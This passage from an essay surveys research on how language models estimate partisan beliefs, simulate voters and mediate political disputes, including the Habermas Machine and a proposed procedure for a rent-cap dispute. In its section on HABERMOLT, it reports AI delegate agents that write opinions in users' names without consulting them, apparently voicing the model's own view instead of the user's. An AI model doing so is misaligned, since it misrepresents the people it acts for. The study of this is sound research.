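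For large groups, an assistant's estimates can be checked against surveys. In the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey, people place themselves on scales from 1 to 7, for example from a government health insurance plan (1) to private insurance (7). Researchers can then calculate each party's average position and how widely its members vary. An assistant can get either one wrong. If Republicans average 5 and range from 2 to 7, an assistant that describes them all as 5s misplaces most of them, even though it has the right average.

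### The perception gap

People often misjudge these distributions. The perception gap is the difference between what a group believes and what others think it believes. *The Perception Gap* (Yudkin, Hawkins and Dixon, 2019) examined it among Americans and was produced for More in Common, an organisation that works against social division. In the figures reported by VOA, 85% of Republicans agreed that "properly controlled immigration can be good for America", while Democrats guessed that about half would, a gap of roughly 35 percentage points. Republicans guessed that almost half of Democrats think "most police are bad people", when 15% do. Overall, each side thought extreme views were about twice as common on the other side as they were.

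The size of the gap depends heavily on which statements people are asked about. More in Common acknowledges this and says it counted a view as extreme if the other party would call it extreme. *What We Get Wrong About Each Other* reports that in More in Common's 2022 study of attitudes to history, 93% of Republicans agreed that Americans have a responsibility to learn from the past, but Democrats estimated that only 35% would. Few people would reject that statement, so there is a lot of room to underestimate agreement with it. Victoria Parker reports in *The Atlantic* that people hold caricatured views of the other side on culture-war issues but are more accurate about taxes and health care.

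Other researchers doubt that people misjudge the average member much. Lelkes, in *American partisans misperceive the diversity, not the extremity, of other partisans’ attitudes*, argues that a popular way of measuring these perceptions inflates them considerably, as do inattentive participants. Lelkes and two co-authors had more than 9,400 people imagine 20 Democrats or Republicans and rate each one's views on abortion, gun control or immigration on a scale from 0 to 10. According to Annenberg School for Communication's *New Study Reveals Democrats and Republicans Vastly Underestimate the Diversity*, participants did not significantly exaggerate how extreme the average member was, but they underestimated the diversity of views in both parties by more than a factor of two.

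These results are hard to reconcile. Someone who has the average right but imagines too little variety should usually underestimate the number of extremists, whereas More in Common found that people's estimates are twice the true number. Part of the explanation may be whom people picture. Druckman, Klar and colleagues, in *(Mis)estimating Affective Polarization*, found that people asked about "Democrats" or "the Republican Party" picture politically engaged ideologues. People asked to imagine 20 separate members may picture more ordinary voters.

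Members also misjudge their own side. In *Partisans Overestimate Their Side's Intolerance*, which covers four studies with 7,082 participants, both Democrats and Republicans thought their fellow partisans were more extreme than those partisans actually were. A language model learns both from what a Republican says about Republicans in general and from what many Republicans say about themselves, and the first is therefore weaker evidence of what Republicans think.

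### How models exaggerate the parties

In *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) asked six models to estimate where the Democratic and Republican parties stand on ten political questions. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 72B. The researchers compared the models' answers with ANES data on where Democrats and Republicans placed themselves. ANES participants had estimated the parties' positions too, so the study also shows how accurately people estimate them.

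The models put Republicans too far to one end and Democrats too far to the other, and exaggerated more than people did. Jeoung and colleagues describe the error with a formula:

estimated Republican average = actual Republican average + γ × (actual Republican average − actual Democratic average)

The estimate is right if γ (gamma) is 0, and if γ is above 0, it places Republicans too far from Democrats by γ times the real difference. Averaged over the questions, γ was 0.44 for people, 0.89 for GPT-4 and 1.66 for both GPT-3.5 and Gemini. If Republicans really averaged 4.5 and Democrats 3.5, people would estimate the Republican average at about 4.9, while GPT-4 would estimate 5.4 and Gemini 6.2. The values varied a lot between questions. Llama 3 8B, at 0.59, was not far from people.

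The researchers link this to the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging a group by whatever sets it apart. About 10% of people of Irish descent have red hair, compared with less than 2% of people worldwide. This difference makes red hair a memorable sign of being Irish, even though most people of Irish descent don't have it. A model that describes Republicans by what distinguishes them from Democrats would make the same mistake.

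The comparison is flawed because the models estimated the position of "the Republican Party", which could mean its leaders or its platform, while the survey averages describe its voters. People who answered the same question exaggerated less, so the wording can't explain all of the models' error.

Jeoung and colleagues also tried warning the models about the heuristic, asking for reasons, and asking for a revised answer. On their measure of stereotyping, GPT-4 scored 115 without these prompts and between 25 and 33 with them, while real survey answers scored 18. But the warning raised Llama 3 8B's score from 11 to 17, so a prompt that helps one model may not help another.

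#### Newer models

Those six models date from 2023 and 2024. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, by having them act out personas, which are descriptions of a person. They based each persona on one real person's answers to the 2020 ANES. It gave the person's age, job, party, vote and interests, and said they "love" whatever they had rated very high and "hate" whatever they had rated very low.

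Each persona then rated both parties from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The gap between the ratings for its own party and the other was 15 points larger than in the real people's answers. Every Democratic persona called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every Republican persona said the same of Democrats. These results come from GPT-4o mini, but the researchers report that the other models' results were consistent with them.

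Deleting the lists of loves and hates brought the warmth gap back to the survey's level but did not reduce the insults. The insults lessened only when the researchers also deleted the person's party, but then the warmth gap was too small. Adding "You love soccer" or "You hate soccer" did not weaken the effect of the political details either.

Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the cause is salience. A survey records people's opinions, but not necessarily how much they care about them. Someone who rarely thinks about politics may still rate a politician 5 out of 100 when an interviewer asks. The persona turns that rating into "you hate" this politician, and the model reads it before every answer.

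Larger models aren't necessarily more accurate. *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (2026) compared simulated social contacts with those that survey participants reported. Two Llama models and Qwen2.5 72B gave Democratic voters too many Democratic contacts and Republican voters too few. Such errors did not disappear in larger models.

### Talking to a simulated opponent

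A caricature can still be more accurate than what the asker already believes. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (July 2026), Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues ran five preregistered studies (they recorded their planned analysis in advance) with 3,960 American partisans. They use "synthetic contact" to mean a conversation with a chatbot that represents the other party.

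In Study 2, where the bot's accuracy matters most, 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans answered six questions about buying environmentally friendly products on a scale from 1 to 5, with higher numbers meaning more concern for the environment. Participants also estimated how a typical member of the other party would answer, talked for ten minutes with a GPT-4o bot playing such a person, and estimated again. The researchers asked the bots the same six questions.

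| | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Their actual average | 3.728 | 4.149 |
| The other party's estimate before the chat | 2.16 | 3.96 |
| The bot representing them | 3.084 | 4.577 |

The bots were 1.49 points apart (4.577 vs. 3.084), about 3.5 times the 0.42-point gap between the real parties (4.149 vs. 3.728).

Even so, the Republican bot could make Democrats' estimates of Republicans more accurate. Democrats' average estimate was 2.16, which was 1.57 points below the true figure of 3.73. The bot's figure of 3.08 was only 0.64 points too low, so a Democrat who started at the average and moved any part of the way towards the bot's figure would become more accurate. A Democrat who already knew the true figure would become less accurate by moving towards the bot's.

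Republicans became slightly more accurate after the chat, even though their average estimate of Democrats had been only 0.19 points too low and the Democratic bot was 0.43 too high. High and low guesses partly cancel in an average, and individual Republicans were off by 0.70 points on average before the chat, so many of them could still learn from the bot. Their average error fell to 0.54, while that of Democrats fell from 1.68 to 1.05. Lira Luttges and colleagues treat these gains with some caution because Study 2 had no control group and people might improve a little by answering the same questions twice.

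Participants' warmth towards the other party also rose by 4.3 points out of 100. The other four studies were mainly about feelings and behaviour:

- **Study 1** (608 people) measured how much people wanted to avoid such a conversation. Participants chose between three minutes of talk about immigration and a varying number of minutes spent reflecting on their own death. On average, they found three minutes with a human opponent as unpleasant as 9.65 minutes of thinking about death, compared with 5.06 for a bot. The medians were only 3.38 and 3.00, so a minority who strongly disliked the idea of a human opponent produced most of the difference.
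- **Study 3** (679 Democrats) added controls. Those who talked to a Republican bot rated Republicans at 29.2 out of 100 for warmth, compared with 17.0 for those who debated cats and dogs with a bot and 17.1 for those who played Space Invaders.
- **Study 4** (1,069 people from both parties) offered a choice between talking to a real opponent for three minutes and reflecting on death for three minutes. After five minutes with an opposing bot, 67% chose the conversation, against 61% after the cats-and-dogs chat.
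- **Study 5** (1,104 Democrats) tested whether the warmth lasts. Right after a five-minute chat, it was 9.75 points higher than in the control group. A week later, among the 924 who came back, the difference was 1.03 points, too small to distinguish from zero in the planned analysis. An analysis based on ranks suggested that about a fifth of the effect remained.

Lira Luttges and colleagues argue that the warmth came more from information than from friendliness. In GPT-5.4-mini's ratings of the conversations, the political bots differed from the cats-and-dogs bots most in how much they contradicted stereotypes. But the scoring instructions gave the lowest mark to any conversation that represented no social group, so the cats-and-dogs bots were bound to score badly.

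Greater warmth also doesn't show that a bot described its party correctly. In Studies 4 and 5, the bot was instructed to be warm and funny, to recognise what was reasonable in the other side's view and to admit its own side's mistakes. Many real partisans would do none of this. An assistant that described every Republican this way might make Democrats like Republicans more while misleading them about what Republicans think.

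### Making simulated groups more accurate

#### Invented life stories

A model told only that someone is a Republican may answer as outsiders imagine a Republican would. Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, tried to avoid this by giving each persona a long life story. They generated about 40,000 stories by having models answer open-ended interview questions as invented people, while another model rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones. They then chose stories that matched the demographics of real survey participants and had models answer the surveys in character.

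They compared the results using Wasserstein distance, which measures how far answers would have to move to turn one distribution into another. They report improvements of up to 87%. In one test, filtering out contradictions reduced the distance by 41% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans.

In this study, short descriptions often made the simulated parties too similar. Real Democrats rated Democrats 1.63 points better on traits such as honesty and intelligence than real Republicans did. Mistral Small produced a difference of 0.05 when given only demographic facts and 1.02 when given life stories. Simulated partisans are therefore often but not always exaggerated, and correcting every model towards the centre would make some of them less accurate.

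Kang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o with a method in which the model first writes expert reflections on the persona. The difference it produced, 1.26, was fairly close to the real one. But its effect size, which is the difference divided by the spread of answers, was 3.63, compared with 2.21 for people. These figures imply a spread of 0.35 for GPT-4o and 0.74 for people, so the simulated partisans varied less than half as much as real ones. Lelkes found that people make the same mistake.

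#### Real interviews

Invented life stories can repeat whatever stereotypes the model learned. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, instead had an AI interviewer speak with 90 real Americans about their lives, a $30 federal minimum wage, and whether companies should prefer domestic job applicants. GPT-4.1 then read each transcript and predicted whether that person supported each policy. Its predictions matched people's pre-interview positions 82% of the time.

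Agora presents each interviewee's views separately, unlike AI mediators, which write a single statement for a whole group. Users draft a policy, see a prediction of how much each interviewee would support it, and can listen to clips of that person explaining their views. In a trial with 44 students, those who could hear the clips rated their understanding of other people's perspectives higher than those who saw only the predicted support (5.60 against 4.72). Their drafts also acknowledged opposing views more often.

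The 82% figure probably overstates the system's accuracy. The interviewer had asked about those two policies, so GPT-4.1 often only had to recognise an opinion the person had already stated. The students, however, wrote new policies that nobody had voted on. Agora also picks clips that support its prediction, so when the prediction is wrong, the user hears a real person apparently arguing for a view they don't hold, which is more convincing than a wrong number.

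#### Checks before simulating anyone

Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, propose three cheap checks to run before paying for a survey. They had seven models or model versions rate how harmful various claims could be, speaking as a man, as a woman or from a neutral point of view.

- *Consistency.* If men average 3 and women 5, the average person has to fall somewhere between them. Mistral Large failed this on all four divisive topics.
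- *Stability.* Minor updates shouldn't change a group's opinions much. GPT-3.5's ratings as a man of claims about Black Americans moved by about two points in seven months.
- *Expectations.* Men and women should differ over abortion, but not over "A circle is round". All three versions of GPT-3.5 showed differences on both, and GPT-4 showed almost none on either.

No model passed all three checks. Newer models may do better, but passing would still not prove that a simulation is accurate. A model is more likely to pass the check on expectations if it repeats a stereotype that the researchers share. A model that made Republicans and Democrats 3.5 times as far apart as they are could be consistent and stable, and look right to anyone who already pictured them that way.

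People who work on these methods still advise against relying on them alone. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) warns against simulating opinions without validation, and *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) warns against replacing surveys with simulated samples, especially for groups that rarely appear in training data. If a good survey exists, an assistant can report it, with the date, the wording of the question and the share who disagreed. Sam learns more from "In a 2019 survey, 85% of Republicans agreed" than from "Republicans believe", and he can check it.

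### From the group to one member

Suppose a perfect poll of the town asks people how worried they are about high rents, on a scale from 0 to 10, and opponents of the cap average 5. If half of those opponents answered 2 and half answered 8, the average is off by 3 points for every one of them, including Ruth.

Describing a group by its majority views has a similar problem. Suppose 70% of opponents hold the majority view on each of five housing questions. If their answers to different questions were unrelated, only 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 17% of them would hold all five majority views. Real opinions tend to go together, so the true share would be higher, but a portrait of the "typical opponent" could still be wrong about most opponents on at least one question.

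An average can also be right only because errors for different groups cancel out. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) compared models with people in an experiment on affordable housing, measuring the difference between homeowners' and renters' responses. Among Republicans, the difference was −0.335 for people but only −0.044 for a Qwen model. Among independents, it was −0.326 for people and −0.500 for Qwen. These errors partly cancelled, so Qwen looked more accurate overall than it was within either group.

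Group figures are still useful as a starting point. If 70% of opponents expect a cap to slow building, then 0.7 is a reasonable prior probability that Ruth expects this too, provided the assistant knows nothing else relevant about her. The assistant should tell Sam that the estimate comes from the group figure.

Sam may also want to know what would change her mind, which a survey average can't show. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, from August 2026, tested this kind of prediction using ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes it. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's mind. Eight models, including GPT-5.5, judged each reply separately.

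When models answered as the poster, the best one, GPT-5.5, was right about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers report this as a Cohen's kappa of 0.178, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The worst model scored 0.079. Models predict a change of mind less often when they judge the poster's reaction in the third person, but for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite this mostly replaced one kind of error with another. In the first person, it wrongly predicted a change of mind in 37.6% of its judgments and missed a real one in 8.0%. In the third person, those figures were 8.6% and 38.2%.

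Replies that brought in new material were more likely to persuade the posters, but the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. The models also agreed with one another more than with the posters, so asking several of them would not be much of a safeguard.

The task may be hard for anyone. The study checked the models' predictions against the posters' reactions, but it didn't test how well other people could predict those reactions. A poster who changed their mind later in the discussion also still counted as unpersuaded by the first reply. But Sam, like the models, would have an argument and a description of what Ruth thinks. If he asks an assistant whether the town's records would change her mind, he should treat the answer as little better than a guess.

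## Representing each side in a mediated political dispute

Suppose the town council asks an AI system to help supporters and opponents of the rent cap reach an agreement. The system has to describe Ruth's view to Sam and Sam's view to Ruth. Both read the descriptions, so each can object if the system gets their view wrong. Ruth can't do this when Sam asks about her in private, because she never sees the answer. But the mediating system is also meant to help them agree, and wording that does so may not accurately describe what any of them thinks.

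### How the Habermas Machine works

Researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator and named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on small groups in the United Kingdom, usually of five people. It works as a "caucus mediator", which means that it deals with each person privately and the participants never talk to one another. For a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, the procedure is as follows:

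1. Each participant has five minutes to write down what they think and why. The answers averaged 65 words.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A second, smaller model takes each participant's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the 16 candidates.
4. A ranked-choice voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. Under this rule, near-copies of a statement don't split its vote.
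5. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several statements. The participants rate and rank these themselves, and the same voting rule picks the winner.
6. Each participant privately writes a critique of the winning statement.
7. The machine drafts revised statements using the critiques, and the participants rank those too. Finally, they choose between the first winner and the revised one.

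One question takes about 15 minutes. Both models are versions of Chinchilla, an older DeepMind language model. The researchers trained the first on group statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the second on earlier participants' rankings.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (January 2026), the team's own later assessment, that the simulated election in steps 3 and 4 did the most to raise endorsement. It also comes closest to belief attribution, because the second model has to predict from Ruth's paragraph how much she would like a sentence. But it predicts only that, and it could do so well without representing her reasons. The paper also warns that such a model may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or have trouble putting their views into words. The simulated election would count their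 predicted votes equally, even though some would be wrong.

### What the experiments found

The study had 5,734 participants, all adults living in the UK. Most came from an online recruitment platform, but 200 formed a virtual citizens' assembly that matched the population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and social class.

In one experiment, 75 groups compared the machine with a human mediator, a randomly chosen group member who had some training and was promised a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were longer on average (126 words against 105), but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, judged the machine's statements clearer and more informative. Their ratings showed no significant difference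 in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view, the two measures most relevant to accurate representation.

Participants preferred the statement revised after their critiques to the first one in about two-thirds of cases. In a further experiment, people ranked revisions higher when the machine had received their critiques than when it hadn't, so the preference wasn't just for the latest statement.

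Groups also moved closer to agreement. The gap between the percentage of a group on one side of a question and the percentage on the other grew by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Opinions did not converge among 372 people who read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator. Opinions converged to a similar degree when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so the cause may be mediation in general rather than AI in particular.

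#### Did the minority gain or lose?

Two later accounts of this study describe different results, and the original paper supports both. The team's 2026 assessment reports that the statements the machine wrote after the critiques tended to over-weight minority views. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, reports that people's support afterwards tended to increase more for majority positions. (Sharoff also describes all 5,734 participants as a representative sample, but only the 200 in the assembly were representative.)

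Tessler and colleagues used a program that turns a passage into a list of 768 numbers. They used these numbers to place every opinion and statement on a line from a clear "no" to a clear "yes", then calculated what mix of majority and minority opinions would fall at the same point as the group's statement. For example, if the majority's opinions were at 1 and the minority's at 0, a statement at 0.64 would give the minority a weight of 0.36. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the first statements, matching their share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised ones.

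The researchers asked people for their position before and after the mediation. The majority grew in 29–32% of the rounds that began with disagreement, and the minority grew in 20–26%. A minority can therefore get more than its share of the text while losing members to the majority.

Neither measure shows whether the statement described the minority correctly. A line from "no" to "yes" doesn't record reasons. "We oppose the cap because it will slow building" and "we oppose the cap because it will cost landlords money" might fall at about the same point, although Ruth would accept only the first as her view.

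### What a shared statement leaves out

Suppose Ruth and Sam both endorse this sentence: "The town should protect tenants from sudden rent rises without discouraging new building." A reader couldn't tell from it that Ruth opposes the rent cap and Sam supports it, or that Ruth believes permits fell by half in the neighboring town. If she stopped believing that figure, a record of her beliefs would have to change, even though the shared sentence would stay the same.

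People can also endorse a statement without believing it. The 2026 paper explains that in linguistics, "common ground" means what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they personally believe it. Ruth might endorse the sentence because the process seemed fair, or because she expects nothing better. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that an endorsement may sometimes express a "settled disagreement".

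Their surveys give some idea of how well a joint statement can represent a person's own view. Asked at the end of each round which text best expressed what they now thought, participants picked the final group statement 66.6% of the time and their own original opinion 33.3% of the time. They reported no change of view 60.3% of the time, so even if everyone whose view had changed picked the group statement, about 27% of the answers must have come from people who hadn't changed their minds and still preferred the group's wording. Perhaps it put their view better than they had. But in the other third of cases, a mediator who kept only the group statement would have discarded the text that better expressed the participant's view.

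The mediator would also lose information it needs later. Suppose Ruth agreed to a weak cap only because she thought a strong one would halve the number of permits. The correct figure might change her mind, but a mediator with only the joint statement wouldn't know that her agreement depended on that prediction, or that someone should show her the records.

This loss probably gets worse with scale. For a thousand residents, the 2026 paper suggests 100 virtual tables of ten people. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, then among those groups. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, an advantage over a single summary of a thousand opinions. But each level summarises the one below it, and a figure that only Ruth mentioned would probably be dropped at the first level.

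### Whether agreement is the right aim

In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández argues that the Habermas Machine treats agreement as a necessary outcome. Its process can't end with the finding that two positions are irreconcilable. Participants also can't defend their reasons to one another, so the machine takes their preferences as given, whereas deliberation is supposed to let people examine and change them. On Palomo Hernández's reading, Habermas asks only that people enter a discussion open to agreement, and calls consensus "unattainable".

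Other critics share parts of this view. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, thinks AI can help deliberation but questions the kind of agreement a consensus generator produces. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, object that such tools take the politics out of political decisions.

In Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, Henrik Skaug Sætra objects that the 2024 study did not measure whether people understood opposing views better afterwards, so the machine may have produced wording they could agree on without resolving the underlying tension. The 2026 paper mentions that participants often reported learning about other viewpoints, but people can be wrong about whether they have learned something. A better test would be to ask Sam, before and after the mediation, what Ruth believes, and compare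 his answers with hers. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), which favours such systems, also calls for benchmarks that include perspective-taking.

The defenders mainly reply that mediation doesn't have to aim for consensus. According to the 2026 paper, a group statement can take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which shows what the next discussion or vote should be about.

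AI mediation doesn't have to hide conflict, because the same models could easily draft a list of disagreements. This is a weaker defence of the system the team tested, which picks the statement it predicts people will endorse most. Nothing in the procedure requires that statement to mention what they disagree about.

Voting is also a bad way to check such a list. If Ruth and four supporters of the cap voted on the sentence "Opponents of the cap mainly want to protect landlords," it could win four to one, even though Ruth is the only one of them who knows what she wants. For a mediator to describe a disagreement accurately, each side has to approve the sentences about itself, and the other side's votes on those sentences shouldn't count.

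Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes that every draft include a "tension" line naming the value conflicts it leaves unresolved. Software would also trace each clause to the contributions behind it, partly by regenerating the clause without a given contribution to see how much it changes. Participants could then flag any clause that misrepresents them. Nobody has yet tested this design, and the tracing would be uncertain because two people may have made the same point. Tessler and colleagues suggest the simpler step of showing participants the machine's predictions of their preferences and letting them correct the mistakes.

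### Delegates for people who are absent

The participants in those experiments wrote their own opinions. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents write them instead. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and then joins discussions on a schedule without consulting the user each time. In every discussion it writes an opinion in the user's name and ranks the proposed group statements, and it can also propose one of its own. When the paper appeared in May 2026, the site had hosted 140 discussions and 2,404 opinions.

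Agents' opinions resembled one another more when the agents had not interviewed their users about the topic. The average similarity between opinions in the same discussion was 0.745 without an interview and 0.649 with one, where 1 is the closest possible match. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer notes about their users did not write more distinctive opinions. Low and colleagues think the agents may be expressing the underlying model's view of a topic instead of the user's.

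The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who completed an interview may already have had more unusual views. Similar opinions can also be accurate if the users actually agree. The researchers did not ask users to rate how well each opinion matched their own.

Users can correct what an agent writes, and a weekly email points them to something the agent may have got wrong. Yet of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site, only 8 had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied or may not have looked. When a user does make a correction, the agent can take it into account in future discussions, but similar opinions it has already submitted don't change. The site also can't distinguish corrections of an agent's mistake from changes of mind, and only the first kind of revision means the original attribution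 was false.

The site also records preferences that neither the user nor the agent has expressed. Whenever someone proposes a new statement, the site inserts it in the middle of every existing ranking, where it stays until the agent responsible for that ranking moves it. This lets the vote count continue.

If Ruth can't attend the meeting, an agent that knows her general outlook could still write something useful about the cap. But the result is a prediction, just like an estimate based on what most opponents think. The mediator should label it as a prediction until Ruth has read it and agreed.

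### An AI mediator against a human one

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) compared AI and human mediators in a fictional dispute over a basketball jersey. The buyer believes the seller sent the wrong one, and the seller believes the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a bad review of the other. 164 people played the seller, and GPT-4o always played the buyer. Some disputes had no mediator, and in the rest the mediator was either GPT-5 or a person with no professional training.

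Negative emotion in the sellers' messages fell from 0.24 to 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1, after the AI mediator spoke, but did not fall significantly after the human mediators spoke. A language model scored the emotions, and its scores agreed only moderately with people's. The AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities, and the humans at 7% of theirs. Someone still walked away in 47% of disputes with the AI mediator, compared with 58% with a human mediator and 54% with no mediator, but differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

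The experiment provides little evidence about whether the mediators represented each side accurately. The mediators could see how the parties had divided 100 points among the things they cared about, such as the refund and the reviews, so they didn't have to work out anyone's priorities. In one message that the paper reprints, the AI summarises what each side *wants* (a refund, an apology, a change to a review) but leaves out their disagreement about the listing.

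That may be good mediation for a dispute over a jersey, where the parties can agree on a partial refund without deciding who misread what. The rent cap is harder to settle this way because the council has to base its policy partly on how much construction it expects the cap to prevent, and a bargain between Ruth and Sam won't change that amount.

### A procedure for the rent cap

*A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration* (Cho, Zachry and McDonald, 2025) describes mediation as usually having six stages. The mediator introduces the process, the parties present their views, the mediator identifies the issues, and then they generate options, evaluate them and close the mediation. Representing beliefs happens mostly in the second and third stages. The procedure below combines ideas from the research above, but none of these studies tested it as a whole.

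**1. The mediator records each side in its own terms.** It asks Ruth and Sam for their views separately. Ruth's record might read: "Permits fell by half in the next town after it brought in a cap. A cap is unfair to people who saved for years to buy a flat to let." Sam's might read: "Rents here have risen faster than wages. People who grew up in this town shouldn't have to leave it." The mediator marks anything it inferred. If Ruth speaks for other opponents of the cap, the mediator also notes how many of them hold each view.

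**2. Each side confirms its own record.** Ruth reads the account of her view and says whether it is what she already thought. Sam gets no vote on it. Her approval establishes what she is willing to have others attribute to her, but it doesn't guarantee that she is sincere. People may exaggerate their views to pull an agreement in their direction, a risk the 2026 paper also raises for the Habermas Machine.

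This step can also catch mistakes that come from missing local knowledge. Cho and colleagues interviewed 14 Wikipedia editors about disputes on the site, who noted that AI summaries often missed things specific to their community. Everyone in Ruth's town may know that "the developers" means one family firm, but a model would probably interpret the phrase as developers in general.

**3. Sort the disagreements.** The mediator marks which ones concern facts and which concern values.

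| Question | Ruth | Sam | Kind | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How far did permits fall next door? | By half | Much less than that | Fact | The town's records |
| Did the cap cause the fall? | Yes | He doubts it | Fact, but hard to establish | A comparison with similar towns |
| Would a cap slow building here? | Yes, badly | A little | Prediction | Evidence can narrow the range |
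| Is a cap fair to small landlords? | No | Yes | Value | No record can |
| Which matters more, lower rents now or more homes later? | More homes | Lower rents | Value | No record can |

People on opposite sides of a political dispute may still agree about what they are disagreeing over. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) describes this kind of agreement, which the political theorists Simon Niemeyer and John Dryzek call "meta-consensus". People can accept the same values as legitimate, the same beliefs as credible and relevant, or the same options as open. For example, Sam may think that lower rents matter more than new homes and still accept that wanting new homes is a respectable reason to vote against him.

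The mediator should also find out how much each factual disagreement matters. It could ask Ruth, "If permits had fallen by only a tenth, would you still oppose the cap?" If she would, correcting the figure won't resolve the dispute, and the time is better spent discussing fairness.

**4. The mediator states the evidence separately.** It writes this part in its own name: "The neighbouring town's records show that permits fell by a tenth, but not whether the cap was the cause." It doesn't edit its record of Ruth's view to match the evidence.

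**5. The joint statement should be drafted last, with the records kept attached.** The Habermas Machine's method would suit this step well, because the group statement no longer has to be the only account of what anyone thinks.

### When only one side has a fact wrong

If all of Sam's factual claims hold up and Ruth's figure does not, the only correction on the page of evidence will count against the opponents of the cap. They may conclude that the mediator is on Sam's side.

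The mediator could avoid this by leaving the evidence out. The Habermas Machine in effect leaves it out because it can't check facts, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement. The council might then vote based on a figure five times too high. The mediator could instead delete the figure from Ruth's record, but this would hide one of her stated reasons. Or it could search Sam's case for a mistake to set beside hers, but then it would be checking him harder than her in order to look fair.

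A better approach is for Ruth and Sam to agree on the rules at the start, before anyone knows which side they will disadvantage. They decide which sources count and agree that the mediator will check every factual claim that can be tested against those sources. The mediator then publishes all the results, including the claims that passed. Developers often ask their assistants to be balanced on political topics, and this approach can be balanced even if one side is corrected more often, because both sides faced the same test.

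The mediator can also show Ruth the records privately before it publishes anything. She may have a good answer, for instance that she was counting homes and the records count permits. If she changes her mind, the mediator updates her record and notes the date. If she doesn't, her record still reads "half". She should confirm her record before she sees the evidence, because otherwise the mediator may talk her out of a belief and then report that she never held it. The 2026 paper warns about this sort of influence, and says that an AI that brings facts into a deliberation could end up "cooking the books" by silencing minority views or taking decisions out of people's hands.

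Tessler and colleagues also discuss letting participants correct one another, much as users of the social network X can attach notes to misleading posts. Participants would add context to one another's claims, and the group would see the notes that had won broad support. The mediator would then not have to tell Ruth she was mistaken. But if a note needs support from both sides, opponents of the cap could block an accurate one by voting against it. Broad support is therefore a risky test for whether to make a correction, though it is a sensible way to choose the wording.

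Some unfairness would remain even under a good rule. If Ruth argues mainly with numbers and Sam mainly with appeals to fairness, far more of her claims can be checked and found wrong. The mediator can reduce this unfairness by listing the claims it could not check, so that nobody assumes they were confirmed. It should also report that permits did fall, since the records support that part of Ruth's claim.

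Sætra worries that people will see AI statements as neutral and so examine them less critically. If that happens, a mistaken correction could harm Ruth more if it came from an AI than if it came from Sam, who everyone knows is on the other side. The mediator should therefore give Ruth the records along with its reading of them, since she has the strongest motive to look for an error.

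## Training a model to attribute beliefs accurately

When a person can't correct an assistant's account of what they believe, the assistant has to get it right on its own. Developers can try to train this skill, but they have to score each answer and decide what to score it against. The writer of an invented story knows what each character believes, but somebody has to find out what a real person believes.

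### Stories with checkable answers

Most published work trains small models on stories like those in false-belief tests. In supervised training, each question comes with its right answer, and the model becomes more likely to produce that answer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, usually with its reasoning, and a program checks them against the answer key. Training then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Reinforcement learning has worked well in mathematics, where models trained on one set of problems often improve on others.

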